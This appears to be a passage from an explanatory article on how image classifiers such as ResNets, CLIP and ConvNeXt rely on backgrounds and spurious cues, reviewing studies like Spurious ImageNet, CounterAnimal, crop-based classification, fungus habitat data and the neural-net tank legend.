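The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Whole images | Chosen 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

Four people shown the chosen pixels of 100 test images named the object correctly 19.2% of the time on average. On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network reached 71.4% accuracy with 10% of the pixels, compared with about 77.5% on whole photographs.

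A network that had seen the whole image selected the 51 pixels that best supported its own answer, in the test images too. The pattern of remaining pixels is therefore partly a record of that answer, so these numbers do not show that 51 pixels of an untouched image are enough. Randomly selected pixels avoid this problem. With them, the images look like scattered dots, but accuracy is about 50%, five times the rate of guessing.

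The evidence about surroundings comes from a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which the pixels that were enough for a confident answer lay mostly along the borders, away from the object. For a pizza they were on the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a street sign they were in the sky. But more than one set of pixels can be enough. On CIFAR-10, the faster search method that Carter and colleagues used for ImageNet also found mostly border pixels, while the original method found other sets that worked equally well. So the sky was enough for the label "street sign", but the network may have responded just as strongly to the sign.

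### Photographs of the cue without the object

A more direct test uses real photographs that contain the cue but not the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* describes a collection of such photographs, Spurious ImageNet. To find the cues, the researchers looked for features that vary strongly among the training photographs of one class and add to that class's score. A person then checked whether each feature showed something other than the object, which took about 13 hours for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. After a second person's check, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained. One was the bird feeder, which is fully visible in 15% of the hummingbird photographs and partly visible in another 15%.

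The researchers chose 100 of these features and, for each, collected 75 photographs that two people agreed showed the feature but not the object. Networks labelled feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Some labelled a photograph of bees on a feeder "hummingbird", although "bee" is also an ImageNet class.

Each class has its own score. For hummingbirds, for example, it is the probability that a network rates a random photograph of a hummingbird as more likely to show one than a random photograph of a feeder without one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The table gives averages over the 100 classes.

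| Network | Trained on ImageNet only | First trained on ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 0.850 | 0.917 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger collection with many more labels, including separate ones for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. A network trained to tell a feeder from a hummingbird should be less likely to treat one as evidence of the other. Even so, these networks often misclassified US flags as flagpoles and shopfronts as bookshops.

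The scores overstate how often such mistakes happen, because the researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers had already mislabelled it. The scores do show that the mistakes occur in unedited photographs.

The same researchers also tested whether networks need these cues for their accuracy. Let *f* be the score for a class and α the part of it that comes from one spurious feature. They replaced *f* with

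*f* − Σ max(α, 0),

where the sum runs over the class's spurious features, so that a feeder could no longer raise the score for "hummingbird". VOLO-D5, a large network trained only on ImageNet, improved from 0.882 to 0.907 on Spurious ImageNet, and its ordinary accuracy stayed at 87.1%. For a weaker network, accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of its new errors were on photographs labelled "balance beam" or "puck" in which the standard cropping had often removed the beam or the puck. There the surroundings were the only evidence left, and using them had given the right label.

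CLIP, which matches images with text, seems less prone to such mistakes. *From What to How* (2025) tested several versions, partly on 50 of the cues from Spurious ImageNet, and found them more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. The CLIP versions did much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with writing in the picture.

### Animals on common and rare backgrounds

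Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, suspected that earlier tests had overstated CLIP's robustness, because researchers had designed them around the mistakes of networks trained on ImageNet. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website where people post wildlife sightings. It has 7,174 photographs of animals against common backgrounds for their kind and 5,926 against rarer ones. One CLIP model recognised polar bears in 97.62% of the photographs with snow and 70.91% of those with grass.

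According to the web page for *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, networks trained on ImageNet were more robust than CLIP. But Wang and colleagues chose the pairs of backgrounds for which a CLIP model's accuracy fell most. A test built around one model's mistakes tends to make that model look worse than others, and they had raised the same objection to earlier tests.

It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from the background, because a polar bear on grass may be in a zoo and photographed from closer up or from another side. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, looked for the part of each photograph that led CLIP to its answer. They grouped patches with similar content, blocked the network's access to each group in turn, and measured how much the match between image and label weakened. They counted an error as background-driven if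 the influential patches lay mainly outside the animal.

CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the photographs with common backgrounds and 46.6% of those with rare ones. The background caused 6.23% of the errors in the first set and 7.26% in the second, or about 2.0% and 3.4% of the photographs in each set. These errors therefore explain only 1.4 of the 14.5 percentage points between the two error rates. In most errors, CLIP confused similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

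This method can detect when a background misleads the network, but it can easily miss errors that occur because a helpful background is absent. Suppose CLIP cannot reliably tell two kinds of bear apart by their bodies, but snow in the background usually lets it choose correctly. When the bear is on grass, CLIP picks the wrong kind, and the patches that influence its choice are on the bear's body. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a confusion between similar animals, even though CLIP would have been right with snow in the picture.

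Removing the background from both sets of photographs avoids this problem. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) used masks to isolate the animals. For two large CLIP models, the gap between the common-background and rare-background sets stayed almost the same, at around 10 points for one model and 6 for the other. For these models, at least, some other difference between the sets must matter.

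Agarwal and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test, though with artificial pictures. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image generator to give each photograph 20 new backgrounds. One CLIP model's accuracy fell by an average of 23.8 points. The drop was close to zero for three classes and above 50 points for three others, so the average describes few classes well.

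They then altered the object's position and size. Moving it lowered accuracy by no more than two points in any of the 18 models they tested. Shrinking it did far more harm, lowering the same CLIP model's accuracy from 52.2% to 25.0% and raising the share of errors driven by the background from 15.6% to 33.9%. This fits the calculation with the blurred stop sign, where a crowd matters more when the sign is hard to read.

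### Whole photographs and crops

*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) argues against treating every frequent combination of object and background as spurious. The aim is a classifier that uses the surroundings when they are informative and ignores them when they are misleading. The method classifies each photograph twice, once whole and once cropped to the object, and chooses between the two answers.

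A separate program, OWLv2, proposes boxes around anything that looks like an object. It does not need to know the possible labels, and it gives each box an objectness score *w*. The classifier labels the contents of each box with some confidence *p*. The method selects the box with the highest product *w*·*p* and accepts its label if

*w*·*p* > *w*₁·*p*ᶠ,

where *w*₁ is the highest objectness score in the photograph and *p*ᶠ is the classifier's confidence in its label for the whole photograph. Otherwise it keeps the label for the whole photograph.

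Suppose OWLv2 finds a sign with an objectness of 0.6 and a pedestrian with 0.5. The classifier labels the sign's box "stop sign" with confidence 0.9, the pedestrian's box "backpack" with 0.8, and the whole photograph "traffic light" with 0.7. The products are 0.54 for the sign, 0.40 for the pedestrian and 0.42 for the whole photograph, so the answer is "stop sign". If the sign is blurred and its confidence drops to 0.5, its product falls to 0.30. The pedestrian's box then has the highest product of any box, but its 0.40 is still below the whole photograph's 0.42, so the method keeps the whole photograph's label, "traffic light".

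When the selected box also has the highest objectness, the rule takes the more confident answer. In one of Janouskova and colleagues' examples, CLIP labels a crop "plug" with 46% confidence and correctly labels the whole photograph "car" with 80%. In another, it correctly labels a crop "apple" with 99% confidence but labels the whole photograph "tennis ball" with 89%.

The models tested were ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network trained on whole ImageNet photographs, and SigLIP2, a vision-language model similar to CLIP. Hard ImageNet has 15 classes whose objects usually appear in the same surroundings. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because classifiers got them wrong, and ObjectNet shows everyday objects in varied places and from varied angles. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

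| Photographs | ConvNeXt, whole | ConvNeXt, object crop | ConvNeXt, combined | SigLIP2, whole | SigLIP2, object crop | SigLIP2, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.35 | 82.23 | 83.38 | 82.12 | 77.15 | 82.41 |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.33 | 76.40 | 81.33 | 74.40 | 57.33 | 73.07 |
| CounterAnimal, common | 87.26 | 89.15 | 89.96 | 91.95 | 90.96 | 92.58 |
| CounterAnimal, rare | 71.62 | 77.64 | 77.69 | 82.42 | 83.02 | 84.31 |
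| ImageNet-A | 10.36 | 29.99 | 25.64 | 60.93 | 64.63 | 65.87 |
| ObjectNet | 25.70 | 39.25 | 37.86 | 60.68 | 59.44 | 64.00 |

On ImageNet, cropping out the surroundings lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy by 0.12 percentage points, or 60 of 50,000 photographs, and SigLIP2's by about five points. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, cropping raised ConvNeXt's accuracy a great deal. Janouskova and colleagues conclude that surroundings help on photographs like those in ImageNet and hurt where they are unusual, and that combining the answers from the cropped and full photographs gives most of the benefit of each.

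### Zooming, missed objects and second opinions

Cropping a photograph to the object removes the surroundings, but it also enlarges the object, because the network still receives an image of the same size. A comparison by Janouskova and colleagues helps to separate the two effects. Cropping every photograph to its centre, regardless of where the object was, raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on ObjectNet from 25.70% to 37.53%, a gain of 11.8 points, compared with 13.6 for the object crops. Centre cropping is a standard step in testing such networks, but the results for whole photographs were obtained without it. Most of the gain on ObjectNet could therefore come from enlarging the object, although a centre crop also removes some of the surroundings.

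On ImageNet-A the centre crop reached 13.77%, compared with 29.99% for the object crops, so finding the object mattered there. But this does not isolate the effect of the background, because a crop around a small object in a corner enlarges it far more than a centre crop would. To separate the two effects, someone would have to blank out the surroundings and leave the object at its original size.

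Some of the losses have a similar problem, because a photograph may contain several objects, and a crop of the wrong one leads to a wrong label even if the surroundings are useless. To measure this, Janouskova and colleagues repeated the test with crops that OWLv2 had selected using the correct label. ConvNeXt's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 82.23% to 83.68%, which is higher than on whole photographs. This figure is an upper limit, since the crops show which of several objects the label refers to.

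Less expectedly, on Hard ImageNet the network trained only on whole photographs was less accurate with label-guided crops (66.27%) than with ordinary ones (76.40%). After additional training on cropped images, it reached 72.27% with ordinary crops and 80.93% with label-guided ones, close to its original 81.33% on whole photographs. Janouskova and colleagues blame poor localisation for the losses on Hard ImageNet, and this explanation fits the results after training on crops. Before that training, however, the network did worse when the crops were better aimed, probably because it had learned to rely on surroundings that a looser or misplaced crop still included.

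Combining two answers can also improve accuracy for a reason unrelated to context. A classifier makes partly different mistakes on two views of the same photograph, and choosing the more confident answer removes some of them. Janouskova and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the improvement. On ObjectNet, SigLIP2 scored 60.68% on whole photographs, 59.44% on crops and 64.00% with the two combined. On ImageNet, the combined answer raised ConvNeXt's accuracy by 1.03 points, and the centre crop alone raised it by 0.54.

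Crops did not help a much larger network, EVA-02, on ImageNet. It scored 90.05% on whole photographs, 88.56% on crops and 89.29% with both. But on ObjectNet, crops raised its accuracy from 57.49% to 61.87%.

The rule also cannot directly detect a misleading background, because it uses only confidence and objectness. On Spawrious, a set of generated dog pictures whose backgrounds change between training and testing, a ConvNeXt trained on whole pictures scored 37.91% and one trained on crops scored 94.31%. The combination scored 82.95%, because the whole-picture network often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

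On whole CounterAnimal photographs, ConvNeXt was 15.6 points less accurate with rare backgrounds than with common ones, and SigLIP2 was 9.5 points less accurate. Cropping reduced these gaps to 11.5 and 7.9 points, or by only about a quarter and a sixth. This supports Agarwal and colleagues' view that the two sets of photographs differ in more than their backgrounds. However, a rectangular crop still includes some background around the animal, so the reductions may understate its role. ConvNeXt had the larger gap although it was trained on ImageNet, so the advantage that Wang and colleagues found for ImageNet-trained networks over CLIP does not extend to every pair of models.

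### Fungi and their habitats

Many fungi grow only in certain places, such as on dead wood or under particular trees, so the surroundings in a photograph can help identify the species. Janouskova and colleagues tested this on FungiTastic, a collection of fungus photographs in which many species look alike. They averaged accuracy over species, so that rare ones count as much as common ones. A ConvNeXt-Tiny trained on whole photographs reached 47.57%, one trained on crops reached 44.96%, and combining the two gave 48.17%. BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for living things, fell from 18.58% on whole photographs to 13.64% on crops.

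Ignoring the surroundings seems to do harm here, though there are other possible explanations. OWLv2 locates fungi less precisely than dogs, and a crop may cut away nearby specimens of the same species, which show it from other angles. In a further experiment with a larger ConvNeXt, whole photographs had no advantage, with an average accuracy over five training runs of 43.50%, compared with 44.00% for crops.

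The larger network also received written records of the habitat, the month and the material on which each fungus grew, and this is better evidence that context helps. The method uses the training records to calculate how common each species is in each habitat, then adjusts the network's probabilities accordingly. If a species makes up 1% of all finds but 4% of those from beech woods, knowing that a find came from a beech wood makes that species about four times as likely, as in the calculation with the crowd.

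| Information added | Whole photograph | Crop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.50 | 44.00 |
| Habitat | 47.26 | 48.22 |
| Material it grew on | 45.42 | 45.77 |
| Month | 45.19 | 45.80 |

Every kind of information raised accuracy. The written record of habitat raised it by 4.2 points on cropped photographs and 3.8 points on whole ones. The difference should have been much larger if the whole photographs already showed the habitat clearly, so the network either learned little about the habitat from the picture or could not use what it had learned. Knowing the habitat improves accuracy on new finds from the same region, but a photograph of the surroundings may be a poor way to supply that information.

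The gain depends on the species living in the same habitats wherever people use the classifier. The link between species and habitat is more stable than most, because it comes from the biology of the fungus rather than the habits of photographers. It could still fail for a species that grows on different trees in another country.

### Road signs, hospitals and the tank story

The finding closest to the stop sign is the street-sign photograph that Inception v3 could label from the sky alone. Carter and colleagues took it as a reason to check the vision systems of self-driving cars for the same fault, but Inception v3 is a general photograph classifier, not a sign reader from a car. *Spurious Features Everywhere* lists traffic signs among the subjects for which researchers have reported spurious features, but this is also a finding about classifiers, not a record of failures on the road.

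It would be hard to prove that a sign's surroundings or position caused a car to misread it. A video from the driver's seat can show that the car failed to stop, but it does not include a second image in which only the surroundings, or only the sign's position in the frame, is different.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* cites a study of a pneumonia-detection program that performed poorly when moved between hospitals because it had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that did well on test images but based its decisions on rulers, which dermatologists had placed beside lesions they already suspected were cancerous.

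The best-known example probably never happened. In the story, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks in photographs, but it learned to recognise the weather instead, because the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that traces the story, collects versions going back to 1992 and finds no primary source. The versions contradict one another, with the network separating American tanks from Russian ones in some and responding to the time of day or how the film was developed in others. The essay suggests that the story grew out of a question the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s about early work on tank recognition. It also concludes that the researchers who did that work had built their training set in a way that avoided the problem.

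The essay corrects a similar story about a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. The network existed, but Ribeiro and colleagues trained it badly on purpose in 2016 to see whether people would notice the fault when shown an explanation of its decisions.
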